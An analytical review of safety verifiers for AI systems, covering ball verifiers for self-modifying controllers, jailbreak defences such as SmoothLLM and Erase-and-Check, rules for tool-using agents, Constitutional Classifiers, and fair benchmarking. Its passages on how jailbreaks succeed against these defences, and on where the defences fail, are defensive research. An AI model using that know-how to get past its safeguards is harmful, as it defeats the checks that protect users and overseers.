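In a run of 500 steps, this verifier accepted all 500 changes, and none was unsafe. But Scrivens had reduced σ to 0.00033 for this run, so a typical change had a length of σ√240, or about 0.005, which fits inside the ball. The classifiers were tested on changes with a typical length of 0.155, about 21 times the ball's radius. At that size, the chance that a random change falls inside the ball is about 10⁻²⁶⁸, so the verifier accepts none in the matched comparison.

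All 500 small changes were safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have scored just as well. The run therefore doesn't measure the false acceptance rate, which requires unsafe cases. The changes also can't have built on one another, because the controller would then probably have left the ball after two or three steps. The total of 500 comes from a different experiment than the other gates' totals, which come from 200 steps and so can't exceed 200.

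A fair test would give every gate the same proposals. The ball verifier is perfectly safe but useless on the large changes. A classifier might also do very well on the small changes, but Scrivens doesn't report testing one on them.

### The ball is also a classifier

The ball verifier maps a list of parameters to "accept" or "reject", so a trained model could in principle learn the same rule. If Scrivens's theorem applied to every rule based on the parameters, it would also apply to the ball verifier, which could then have a false acceptance rate of zero only by rejecting every safe change.

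The theorem doesn't apply to the ball because it assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, meaning that any set of observations that sometimes comes from safe changes also sometimes comes from unsafe ones. In the robot experiment, the safety test always gives the same result for a given list of parameters, so each list is either safe or unsafe. There is therefore no overlap for a classifier that receives all 240 parameters. Such a classifier may still learn badly from 1,000 examples, but the theorem doesn't explain its failure. The theorem can apply to the gates that received only 13 summary statistics, since a safe and an unsafe controller can have nearly the same statistics.

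Scrivens lists perfectly separable cases as an exception. As evidence of overlap, Scrivens reports that safe and unsafe changes are only 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations apart on the MuJoCo tasks. But this is the distance between the two groups' averages. If short changes are safe and long ones unsafe, and both point in random directions, the averages coincide even though length separates the groups perfectly.

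### Proved and estimated constants

The ball is sound only if L is an upper limit. For the 500-step run, Scrivens estimated L by trying 300 changes, taking the largest sensitivity observed and multiplying it by 2.5. The sample could have missed a more sensitive direction.

*Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* also derives constants mathematically for controllers with 84 to 17,408 parameters. For 240 parameters, the derived L is 141 and the radius is 0.0021. A typical change in the 500-step run was more than twice as long as this radius, so a verifier using a ball of this radius would have rejected nearly all of them. The two experiments used different controllers, but their margins were similar. At 17,408 parameters, the radius is only 0.00003.

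The figure of 141 comes from the controller's behaviour along particular paths. A cruder bound for the 240-parameter controller gives 3,227, which would reduce the radius to about 0.0001.

| Experiment | Lipschitz constant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 500 steps, 240 parameters | Estimated | 500 accepted, none unsafe |
| Random tests inside balls, 84 to 17,408 parameters | Derived and estimated | No unsafe change found |
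| MuJoCo arm and swimmer, one ball each | Estimated | 107 and 105 of 200 accepted, none unsafe |
| MuJoCo arm with obstacles, chain of balls | Estimated | Six false acceptances in 400 checks on one of five random seeds |
| Language model fine-tuning | Estimated | No violations on 10 prompts, but violations on 50 |

A chain of balls lets the controller change more than a single ball allows. When the controller has moved some way from its starting point, the full safety test runs again and gives a new margin and a new ball. Ten balls improved the 240-parameter controller's performance by 10.4%, compared with about 3% for the best search inside one ball. However, as the path moved closer to the obstacles, the margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050 and the balls generally shrank. The six false acceptances on the arm show that the estimates can be wrong, because a correct margin and constant would have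 allowed none.

The experiment adjusted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, by training small added matrices with 1.26 million parameters. The ball accepted 158 of 200 training steps without running the safety test of 10 adversarial prompts. When Scrivens repeated the run with 50 prompts, the test rejected 20 of the 49 models it checked, and the final model's score of 0.98 counted as unsafe. The margin seems to be the share of prompts the model passes. If so, the method has a deeper problem, because that share changes in jumps and so has no finite Lipschitz constant.

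### Recomputing the classifier's ceiling

Scrivens also calculates the most useful acceptances a classifier can achieve in N steps if its false acceptance rates add up to at most B. For two bell curves whose averages are Δ standard deviations apart, the best plan spreads the risk evenly, and the maximum is

N · Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With a million steps, a total risk of 1 and Δ = 1, this gives 87. Scrivens compares that with about 500,000 for a ball verifier, which assumes that half of all safe changes fall inside the ball. The result depends heavily on Δ:

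| Separation Δ | Classifier's maximum in a million steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | 2,900 |
| 3 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 226,000 |
| 5 | 597,000 |

At a separation of 5, the classifier overtakes the verifier. Such a classifier, with its threshold halfway between the averages, would make each kind of error about 0.6% of the time, a good but not extraordinary rate. The verifier's 500,000 acceptances also depend on the changes being small. At σ = 0.01, the ball would accept none, while even the weakest classifier in the table would accept some.

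A longer run favours the verifier, because the classifier has to spread the same risk over more steps. Over a billion steps, the classifier with Δ = 5 could make at most about 160 million useful acceptances, compared with 500 million for a verifier that accepts half. The ceiling also assumes an ideal classifier whose operator can set and confirm a false acceptance rate of one in a million. Confirming that rate takes a very large test.

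Scrivens's warning about fixed error rates still holds after these corrections. A gate that accepts 0.1% of unsafe changes has a 63% chance of at least one false acceptance after 1,000 independent unsafe proposals. A sound gate avoids this accumulation, but it helps only if it can accept enough of the changes the system needs.

### Collecting more evidence for later decisions

The classifier's ceiling assumes that every decision is based on equally informative evidence, but a gate can test later proposals more thoroughly. Averaging four times as many independent measurements halves the noise, which doubles the difference between a real improvement and no improvement relative to that noise.

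*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to systems that repeatedly update themselves. The gate compares each candidate with the current system on new test cases and accepts it only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough. One possible schedule allows the kth test an error probability of 0.05/[k(k + 1)]. These probabilities add up to 5%, so the probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most 5%, provided each test is valid and the system cannot alter the gate.

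The extra evidence grows slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of the permitted error. Suppose each candidate raises the average score by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gate should accept it with 90% probability. By Wu and colleagues' formula, about 2,400 paired comparisons are enough for the first test, 6,300 for the thousandth and 9,900 for the millionth.

In four simulated settings, this gate accepted at least one non-improving change in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs. A gate that allowed a 5% error chance on every test did so in 3.35% to 3.95% of runs. The stricter gate required more comparisons and produced smaller gains, and nearly all the additional changes it correctly rejected had no effect rather than a harmful one. In a short test on an image classifier, it accepted an update that raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, then rejected one whose apparent gain of 0.43 points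 disappeared on new draws from the test pool.

Wu and colleagues also prove that acceptances must eventually stop if the total error budget is finite and the strength of the evidence per decision has a fixed limit. This is the case T ≤ Mδ from above, where M is the limit on evidence strength.

### Certifying a larger region of parameters

A sound gate can also be more useful if it certifies a region larger than a ball. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and Sosnin (2025) search for the largest connected region of parameters in which every model provably meets a specification. They move each update back into that region, whatever data or training algorithm produced it.

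*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning. Its region is a box that gives each parameter its own permitted range. Bound propagation usually keeps the network fixed and varies the input, but here the inputs stay fixed and the parameters vary. Suppose a safe action's score exceeds an unsafe action's by 2w, where w is a parameter. If w stays between 0.1 and 0.5, the difference is at least 0.2, so the safe action always scores higher. After each training step, the program moves any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest limit.

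The method needs a list of the unsafe actions in every state that has any, but not a full model of the environment. Its guarantee covers the original task and assumes that the agent always takes its highest-scoring action. Unlike a shield, it makes the policy itself safe, so nothing has to intervene during operation. Anisimov and colleagues tested it only in small grid worlds. Interval bounds also become looser as networks get deeper, which shrinks the region.

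### What even a sound gate misses

A gate could accept any change that comes with a valid proof of improvement, without restricting changes to a ball or box around the current system. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, works this way. It is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. In *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), Moser, Frolov and colleagues prove that such a gate must miss infinitely many real improvements if the changes can be arbitrary programs. Limiting the running time of each test and the number of proposals makes it possible to find improvements reliably, but only improvements on the limited test.

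Accepted changes can then make the system worse. Suppose a program solves four tasks correctly but too slowly for the test's time limit, so its test score is 0. An update makes the program fast enough on one task but breaks another, which raises the score to 1 and lowers the number of tasks solved to three. A second, similar update raises the score to 2 and leaves only two tasks solved. A gate that is sound and complete for the test accepts both updates. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

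## Language models: smoothing certificates, action rules and safety classifiers

Most of the systems discussed so far had an exact test for failure, such as two aircraft within 500 feet of each other or a water tank running dry. No such test exists for a harmful answer from a language model. Developers already use learned classifiers to screen prompts and answers, while formal verification, smoothing and shields are less useful here than in the earlier cases.

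### Why "harmful" is hard to specify

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Engineers can write an exact specification about tokens, such as "the answer never contains this password". "The answer is never harmful" is much harder to specify, because harm depends on what the text means and what someone does with it. Instructions for opening a lock without a key help a locked-out tenant and a burglar equally. A list of forbidden words would block advice on avoiding poisonous plants but miss a dangerous instruction in unusual wording. Answers that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous when combined.

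In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) say that deciding whether an answer is objectionable is difficult and often subjective. They assume a function, JB, that returns 1 for an objectionable answer and 0 for any other. In practice JB may be a search for certain phrases, a person's label or another trained model. The specification "JB returns 0 for every prompt" is precise, but a model proven to meet it could still give harmful answers that JB wrongly scores as 0.

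The set of inputs is also enormous, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Tools in the verification competition struggle with its transformers, which have about 70,000 parameters, even when each input can change only slightly.

### What safeNLP verifies

The competition has one language benchmark, safeNLP, which Kaulen and colleagues describe as covering two subjects. One is questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, which EU law requires chatbots to answer honestly. The other is medical queries, where bad advice can injure someone. For each subject, a small network classifies sentences as positive or negative.

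The designers built each specification in four steps:

1. They took a sentence from the positive class, for example "Are you a robot?", and made variants with the same meaning. They changed characters and words, and had the language model Vicuna rephrase whole sentences.
2. Sentence-BERT, a trained network, turned the variants into lists of numbers called embeddings. The classifier takes 30 numbers as input.
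3. They found the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains the embeddings of all the variants.
4. The specification requires the classifier to label every point in this box positive.

The classifier has 128 ReLUs, two outputs and 4,226 parameters. Verification tools have 20 seconds per case. In 2025, α,β-CROWN refuted 60% of the cases, although the designers had trained the networks to resist attacks within such boxes.

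A refutation may rest on a counterexample that matches no real sentence, because a 30-dimensional box has more than a billion corners and a limited number of variants leaves most of it empty. A proof doesn't cover new rewordings whose embeddings fall outside the box. No one has verified Sentence-BERT, which computes the embeddings. Vicuna wrote some of the variants that set the size of the box, so the specification also depends on a learned model.

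The benchmark therefore covers one small filter within a language system. A proof can show that the filter recognises a set of embeddings as questions about being a robot, but not that the chatbot answers them truthfully. Kaulen and colleagues suggest using verified networks of this kind to screen inputs before they reach a larger model. Ladner and colleagues list the same small classifier in the 2026 competition, so the benchmark still does not cover the language model itself.

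### Why smoothing needs a different kind of noise

Randomized smoothing adds normally distributed noise to pixel values, and a slightly changed pixel value is still valid. A token's number, however, is only a label. If "cat" is number 4,127 and "adjourn" is number 4,128, adding 0.3 to "cat" gives a number that matches no token, and adding 1 gives an unrelated word. A program could add noise to the embeddings instead, but attackers change words, and replacing one word can move an embedding a long way.

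Methods for text therefore change characters or hide tokens at random. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, point out that character changes can make a request unreadable before they provide a useful certificate. They add that a program must leave the developer's instructions to the model intact.

Certificates based on distance are also less useful for text than for images. Someone attacking an image classifier usually wants the picture to look unchanged, which limits the size of the change, but someone attacking a chatbot can write the whole prompt. A certificate for every prompt within ten tokens of a given request doesn't cover the same request written in completely different words.

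### SmoothLLM

SmoothLLM defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse. It works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and change a random share q of the characters in each. The program can replace characters, insert new ones, or overwrite a continuous stretch.
2. Run the language model on every copy.
3. Apply JB to each answer. If more than half are objectionable, the vote is "jailbreak". Otherwise it is "safe".
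4. Return one of the answers that agree with the vote.

Suppose the model handles each of ten copies safely with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A tie counts as safe, so the vote is safe if at least five copies are, which has probability 0.994. If the vote required six, the probability would be 0.967. But voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so it can also reduce safety. If each copy is safe with probability 0.4, the vote is safe with probability only 0.37.

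Robey and colleagues tested an attack that adds machine-optimised text to a request. Without a defence, it succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. When SmoothLLM randomly replaced characters in more than six copies of the request, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time on both models. With only two copies and 10% of the characters changed, the rates were 13.9% and 3.1%. SmoothLLM was much less effective against attacks in ordinary language, only halving their success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

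SmoothLLM multiplies the number of model runs by N, typically 20 or less, while image smoothing can need 100,000 runs for one certificate. SmoothLLM also makes the model less useful. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, with 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Vicuna's accuracy fell from 77.4% to 71.9% and Llama 2's from 76.7% to 70.3%.

### What the certificate assumes

The Gaussian theorem for images holds for any base classifier, but SmoothLLM's certificate depends on an assumption called k-instability, under which the attack fails exactly when at least k characters of the text the attacker added have changed. The probability that one copy is safe is then the probability that random changes alter at least k of those characters, which is a simple counting problem. A binomial formula converts that probability into the vote's success rate.

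Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it fails. An attack's success rate falls gradually as more characters change, and it doesn't reach zero. For one type of change on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

success rate = 0.165 · e^(−0.112k) + 0.043,

which never falls below 4.3%, however many characters change.

They replace the assumption with a weaker one, that the attack is (k, ε)-unstable, meaning it succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k of the added characters have changed. In their example, an organisation accepts ε = 0.05, and the measured curve for random replacement gives k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them added by the attacker, and the program changes 24 at random in each copy. The chance of changing at least six of the attacker's characters is 97.8%, so each copy is safe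 with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 0.929.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that ten copies are typically enough for the organisation's target of 95%, but their formula gives 99.5% for two copies and 99.998% for ten. These figures look too high, because the definition requires ε to hold for each attack separately, while the experiments average over many attacks. An average of 5% could mean that every attack succeeds on one copy in twenty, in which case voting would stop nearly all of them. It could also mean that one attack in twenty succeeds on every copy, and voting would stop none of those, however many copies the program made.

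The measured values also come only from known attacks on two models with 7 billion parameters. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that the curves may not hold for other models and attacks, and they assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence. The image certificate doesn't need measurements of specific attacks, because its worst case includes every attack within the radius.

### Hiding tokens instead of changing characters

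Cheng and colleagues aim for a certificate that makes no assumption about the attack. Their method keeps the developer's instructions but shows the model only a random selection of the user's tokens. It repeats this 100,000 times and takes a majority vote between refusing and complying. Language models handle text with missing tokens badly, so the team fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on such text.

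The idea behind the certificate is sound. If an attacker changes r tokens, any copy that hides all of them is unchanged. Let ρ be the probability that a copy hides all r. In the worst case, every other copy switches to the wrong answer, so the original majority can be safe only if ρ exceeds one half.

The published theorem requires the winner's lead in the vote to exceed only 1 − 2ρ, but its proof requires a lead above 2 − 2ρ. At the recommended setting, each copy shows 70% of the user's tokens. An attacker who changes a single token therefore affects 70% of the copies, which is enough to reverse any vote. By the proof, this setting can't certify robustness to even one changed token.

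| Share of tokens shown | Median radius reported, in tokens | Largest radius the proof allows | Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 68.3% |

The paper reports that 73.5% of test prompts are certified against five changed tokens at the 70% setting, but the error invalidates this figure. Valid certificates require hiding most of the prompt, which removes much of the model's ability to answer. At the 10% setting, its score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing on a four-choice test.

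The measured resistance to attacks doesn't depend on the theorem. Cheng and colleagues report that one attack's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the time per query rose from 0.85 to 1.95 seconds. The 1.95 seconds presumably doesn't include the 100,000 runs needed for a certificate. The certification experiments took about 450 GPU-hours in total.

### Repairing the prompt before the vote

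Lin, Niu and colleagues try to recover the lost usefulness in the other 2026 proposal, *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*. They damage each copy at random and then repair it, for example by correcting the spelling, paraphrasing or summarising. The repair step resembles the denoiser in image smoothing. It gives the language model readable text but seldom restores the attacker's exact wording.

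Their guarantee says that the vote leads to a refusal with probability at least 1 − ε if the model refuses each copy with probability at least

1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

For ten copies and ε = 0.05, this requires a refusal rate of 0.89 per copy. An exact binomial calculation shows that 0.70 is enough, although Lin and colleagues call the bound tight. For two copies, the faster setting they also test, the formula requires a probability above 1 and so guarantees nothing. More importantly, nobody knows the refusal rate for a future attack. The theorem converts a known rate per copy into a rate for the vote, and the paper doesn't report certified rates for individual prompts.

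The experiments are more encouraging. These results are for Vicuna:

| Defence | Success of an attack in optimised text | Success of an attack in ordinary language | Accuracy in following harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 38.1% |
| Filter for improbable text | 0% | 96% | 37.7% |
| Erase-and-Check | 0% | 6% | 19.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Disrupt and rectify | 0% | 20% | 36.7% |

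Disrupt and rectify keeps almost all of the model's usefulness, while SmoothLLM loses nearly half of it. But ordinary-language attacks still succeed against it 20% of the time, rising only to 22% when the attacker can adapt to the defence, and a newer attack succeeded 38% of the time. Processing ten copies took 7.7 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for one. The best version uses a small trained network to choose the repair, so its performance partly depends on the attacks in that network's training data.

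### The judge inside the certificate

All these certificates concern a judge's verdicts. If a new attack made the model answer every copy harmfully, in a style that the judge wrongly passes 80% of the time, the calculation for ten copies would still give 0.994.

Judges also mistake harmless replies for jailbreaks. Robey and colleagues found that heavily altered prompts often led the model to reply that the question was a series of unrelated words. Several common judges count this reply as a jailbreak, so changing more characters sometimes appeared to make the defence worse.

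An operator with a fully reliable judge wouldn't need a vote, because the program could generate one answer, check it with the judge and refuse if it was objectionable. SmoothLLM, oddly, returns an objectionable answer when most of its answers are objectionable. Voting makes more sense with a judge that can only tell a refusal from an attempt to help, which is an easier task. The language model's own training then determines what counts as harmful, and the errors of that training carry over to the certificate.

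Erase-and-Check, an earlier method in Lin and colleagues' comparison, makes this dependence explicit. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. Erase-and-Check runs a safety filter on the full prompt and on the 20 versions made by deleting the last token, the last two, and so on. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. One version is the original request, so if the filter flags that request on its own, the added tokens can't prevent rejection.

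The guaranteed detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests. This is a real certificate built around a learned verifier, but it doesn't cover reworded requests. Checking each prompt many times also raises the rate of false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts. This helps explain why Erase-and-Check halved Vicuna's accuracy in following instructions.

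### Rules for agents that use tools

Specifications become easier to write when a language model acts through tools. An agent sends email or makes payments through structured commands, each with a name and a list of values. A program can therefore check an exact rule, such as "no payment above $100 without the user's approval", before the payment goes out, much as a classical shield checks a valve setting.

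In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) designed a small language for rules of this kind. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. In their tests, the rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe runs by agents that execute code and all hazardous actions by simulated robots. The rules also kept self-driving cars within traffic laws in every scenario. Checking the rules added only milliseconds.

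The checks are exact, but the rules can be incomplete. A rule about the payment command doesn't stop an agent from running a program that makes the payment another way. A limit of $100 per payment allows three payments of $90, and a rule that limits the total needs a record of earlier payments. A classical shield handles both problems if its model includes every available action and enough history. It also checks whether an action could lead to a violation later, while rules like these check only the current command.

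How well the rules work also depends on who writes them. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote them for the simulated robots, about 96% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards. People can inspect and correct such rules before use more easily than they can a trained classifier. The rules may still miss cases, as the fixed code gates in *Bounded Loops* did.

Many important rules can't be checked by ordinary code. For the rule "Do not send private information outside the company", a program can look up whether the recipient works for the company, but deciding whether a message contains private information usually requires a model.

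| Rule | What code can check | What a model has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before paying more than $100 | The amount and the approval | Nothing |
| Send no private information outside the company | The recipient's address | Whether the text is private |
| Delete only files the user no longer needs | The file's location and age | Whether the user needs it |

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a language model to extract rules from policy documents and turn them into logical formulas, grouped by the actions they concern. Before the protected agent acts, the system finds the relevant rules, gathers evidence with tools and code, and combines the results into a verdict. The formulas make the reasoning easier to inspect. However, a model still decides whether some of the conditions are true, and if it makes a mistake, the verdict can be wrong even when the logic is correct.

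Chen and colleagues collected about 3,000 pairs of instructions and agent actions from six web environments, and ShieldAgent caught 90.1% of the violations. Because it missed about one in ten, it is closer to a learned verifier than to a shield, though it can be as strict as a shield on any rule that code alone can check.

### The classifiers developers deploy

For conversations, developers rely on trained classifiers that give a final verdict. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one such system for Anthropic's model Claude. The system focuses on a narrow set of severe dangers, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

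The developers begin with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Language models use it to generate many example conversations, which become the training data for the classifiers. One classifier screens the user's prompt, and another checks Claude's answer as Claude writes it and can stop it partway through.

The constitution is a written specification, but it doesn't define exactly where general chemistry ends and weapons advice begins. The classifiers learn how to treat borderline cases from the models that generate and label the training examples. Developers can revise the constitution and retrain the classifiers when they discover a new danger, which is an advantage over a fixed set of rules.

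In an automated test on synthetic jailbreak prompts, the classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate for real user requests by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%, much less than running the language model ten times would.

The 4.4% is an average over test prompts, so it isn't an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve with many attempts, especially if the attacker learns from each failure.

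Human testing gives a better idea of resistance to such attackers. Specialists spent an estimated 3,000 hours on an early version without finding a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all of the forbidden questions. But that version refused too many harmless requests for practical use. The low refusal rate comes from a later version, so the two results don't describe the same classifier at the same threshold. When Anthropic opened a later version to public testing in February 2025, participants found a universal jailbreak.

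*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an improved design whose classifiers judge an answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer can look harmless in isolation. A classifier that needs little computation screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. The system also uses simple classifiers that read activations Claude has already computed. With these changes, the system needs one fortieth of the computation that a single large classifier of whole exchanges would need. It refused 0.05% of real traffic, and human testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours.

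A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests. If ten of those million requests were dangerous, at least 490 of the refusals would be mistakes. That many mistakes may be acceptable to prevent severe harm, but the refusal rate doesn't show how many of the ten dangerous requests the classifier caught. Researchers have to estimate that from attacks they make themselves, and repeat the estimate after each retraining, because a retrained classifier can miss attacks that the previous version caught.

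## How to test a learned verifier fairly against the three methods

A learned verifier has to improve on what the established methods already achieve. The table sets out the seven cases.

| Case | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Cost | Refusals or needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | A property holds for every input in a range | Right property, correct tool, harmless rounding | Seconds per property in 2026 | None for the three best tools |
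| Image classifiers in VNN-COMP | The label survives every permitted change to one image | As above, and the verified network is the one in use | Seconds to minutes per image | 0% to 38.5% unsolved by the best tool, depending on the benchmark |
| Smoothing on ImageNet | The label is stable within a radius, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate | The smoothed classifier is the one in use, and has no memory | 10,000 to 100,000 runs per image | 26% of test images not certified as correct at radius 0.5 |
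| Shields | No violation, or limited risk at each step | The model covers everything the environment can do | Under a second to hours, before deployment | Some harmless actions blocked |
| Barrier functions | The system never reaches an unsafe state | Right model of motion, right list of unsafe states, correct checker | Training, then seconds to hours of checking | No answer on some larger certificates |
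| Self-modifying controller, ball verifier | Every accepted change passes a fixed safety test | A true upper limit on the controller's sensitivity | 0.01 ms per change, plus a full safety test per ball | Every change of the size the classifiers faced |
| Language models | None for harm itself | The judge is right, and attacks resemble known ones | Up to 20 runs per prompt for voting, much less for classifiers | 0.05% of real traffic for the newest classifiers |

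In the first six cases, engineers could define failure exactly, so a proof or a theorem could apply. Each guarantee still depends on something outside the proof, such as the environment model or the sensitivity limit. The cases differ most in how often the method refuses. Exact tools now settle every ACAS Xu property, while in a matched comparison the ball verifier would have rejected every change. For harmful language, the evidence is mostly average performance on past examples.

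### Why these are the methods to beat

Formal verification, smoothing and shields are the natural baselines for a learned verifier because they address the same questions and have stated limits on their error. If a new classifier judges robustness better than an older one, a user still doesn't know whether it beats a method that makes no false acceptances.

They also run on public benchmarks, including VNN-COMP and the closed-loop competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe. Ladner and colleagues explain that the VNN-COMP organisers published their evaluation platform in 2026, so anyone can run the same procedure on their own server. The developers of a learned verifier therefore don't need to design their own comparison, which could favour their method.

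The main objection is that people want a learned verifier for cases where the other methods can't run. No competition tool can verify a commercial language model, and nobody has a complete environment model for an open conversation. A learned verifier that does worse than α,β-CROWN on a network with 300 ReLUs could still be the best option for a network with billions of parameters.

This is a good objection, but it changes the baseline rather than removing the need for one. Developers should then compare the verifier with what they would do without it:

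- **More testing.** If training and running the verifier costs as much as 100,000 extra tests of the system, the alternative is to run those tests and repair the failures they find.
- **Human review.** Reviewers should judge the same cases in the time they would have at work. Their two acceptance rates also need measuring, because people make mistakes too.
- **Refusing to act.** This has a false acceptance rate of zero but gives up every benefit.

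Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are unsafe, and the verifier accepts 5% of the unsafe ones and 90% of the safe ones. It lets through 5 unsafe requests and 8,910 safe ones. Refusing everything is better if one unsafe acceptance does more harm than about 1,800 safe acceptances do good. Accepting everything lets through 95 more unsafe requests and 990 more safe ones than the verifier does, so it is better if one unsafe acceptance does less harm than about 10 safe acceptances do good. The verifier is the best of the three options only between these limits. The harm from weapons advice could easily exceed the upper limit, and refusing the whole topic would then be better.

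Some systems, such as a drone in flight, cannot always refuse to act, so *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends a fallback such as braking, landing or taking the least risky action. The learned verifier and the shield should have the same fallback when they are compared.

Developers can also usually build a small version of their problem that an exact tool can solve. If the learned verifier misses violations in a network with 13,000 parameters, there is little reason to trust it on a much larger network. Success on the small version doesn't prove that the verifier works on the large one.

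### Giving every method the same task

The details of a fair comparison depend on the competitor.

| Competitor | What to keep the same | What counts as an unsafe case | Where exact answers can come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Network, input set, property | A property with a counterexample | Exact tools on small networks, or planted counterexamples |
| Randomized smoothing | Images, measure of distance, radius | An image whose label changes somewhere within the radius | Linear classifiers, for which a simple formula gives the distance to the boundary |
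| Shield | Environment, agent, starting states, fallback | An action after which the environment can force a violation | A small game that a program has solved completely, such as the water tank |

The size of the change matters as much as the property. Scrivens's classifiers were tested on changes about 30 times as long as the ones the ball verifier accepted, so comparing their totals can't show which gate is better.

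Every method should also get the same computing budget, as in VNN-COMP. A learned verifier may need only milliseconds, so reporting results at several time limits, such as 10 milliseconds, 1 second and 100 seconds, would help. The learned verifier might do better than exact tools at the shortest limit, where they rarely finish, and do worse at the longest. Users could then choose a method based on how quickly they need a decision.

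The developers should finalize the verifier and its threshold before they see the test cases. Kaulen and colleagues report a similar rule in the competition, where participants chose their tools' settings before the final test sets became public.

The results should include both acceptance rates at the same threshold and the share of cases that received no answer. They should also separate easy cases from hard ones. Kaulen's 2026 benchmark does this by sorting cases by how long α,β-CROWN took: up to 10 seconds, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, or no answer. A learned verifier would be most useful in the last group, but nobody knows the right answers there.

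### Planting violations

One way around this is to construct hard cases whose answers are known. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, planted counterexamples in small networks as follows:

1. They chose a random input and a nearby altered version, close to the edge of the permitted range.
2. They trained the network to misclassify the altered version by a small margin, and to classify other inputs in the range correctly even under attack.
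3. They attacked the finished network much harder, with 1,000 random starting points and 5,000 steps from each, and with a second collection of attacks. They kept a planted case only if none of these attacks found a counterexample.

This produced 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. Zhou and colleagues mixed them with ordinary cases so that a developer could not score well by assuming every property was false. In two networks they examined, changing each input value by less than 0.001 on average restored the correct label, which helps explain why the attacks failed.

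The test exposed errors in three established verifiers. α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 10 of the 206 false properties when it used one of its two splitting strategies. All ten came from networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of values with its average. NeuralSAT made the same ten errors because both tools used a software library that mishandled some arrangements of the patches. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

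Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weaker evidence if they share code. A learned verifier trained on α,β-CROWN's verdicts could have learned the same error, and a test that used NeuralSAT's verdicts as the correct answers would have missed it.

The 2023 version of another tool, Marabou, accepted as true 19 of the 20 false properties of vision transformers. In that year's competition, it had reported every case in a vision transformer benchmark as proved, and no other tool had found a counterexample.

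Planted violations measure false acceptances. To measure true acceptances, a test also needs cases that are known to be safe, and failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that a case is safe. The competition's benchmark of 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas has both kinds of case, because its designer knew that 50 of the formulas have a solution and 50 have none.

Neither benchmark resembles the mix of cases in actual use. Planted cases expose errors well, but an error rate measured on them doesn't predict the rate on ordinary cases. A full test needs both planted cases and a random sample from the intended use.

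For harmful language, errors in the labels limit how accurately a test can measure a verifier. If 1% of the cases labelled unsafe are really harmless, a perfect verifier would appear to accept 1% of unsafe cases.

### How many unsafe cases a test needs

Suppose a verifier accepts unsafe cases at a true rate p. The chance that it makes no errors on n independent unsafe cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it makes none, setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate, which is about 3/n.

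| Limit on the false acceptance rate | Unsafe cases needed, with no errors | Chance that at least one of 1,000 unsafe attempts succeeds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 10% |
| One in a million | 3 million | 0.1% |

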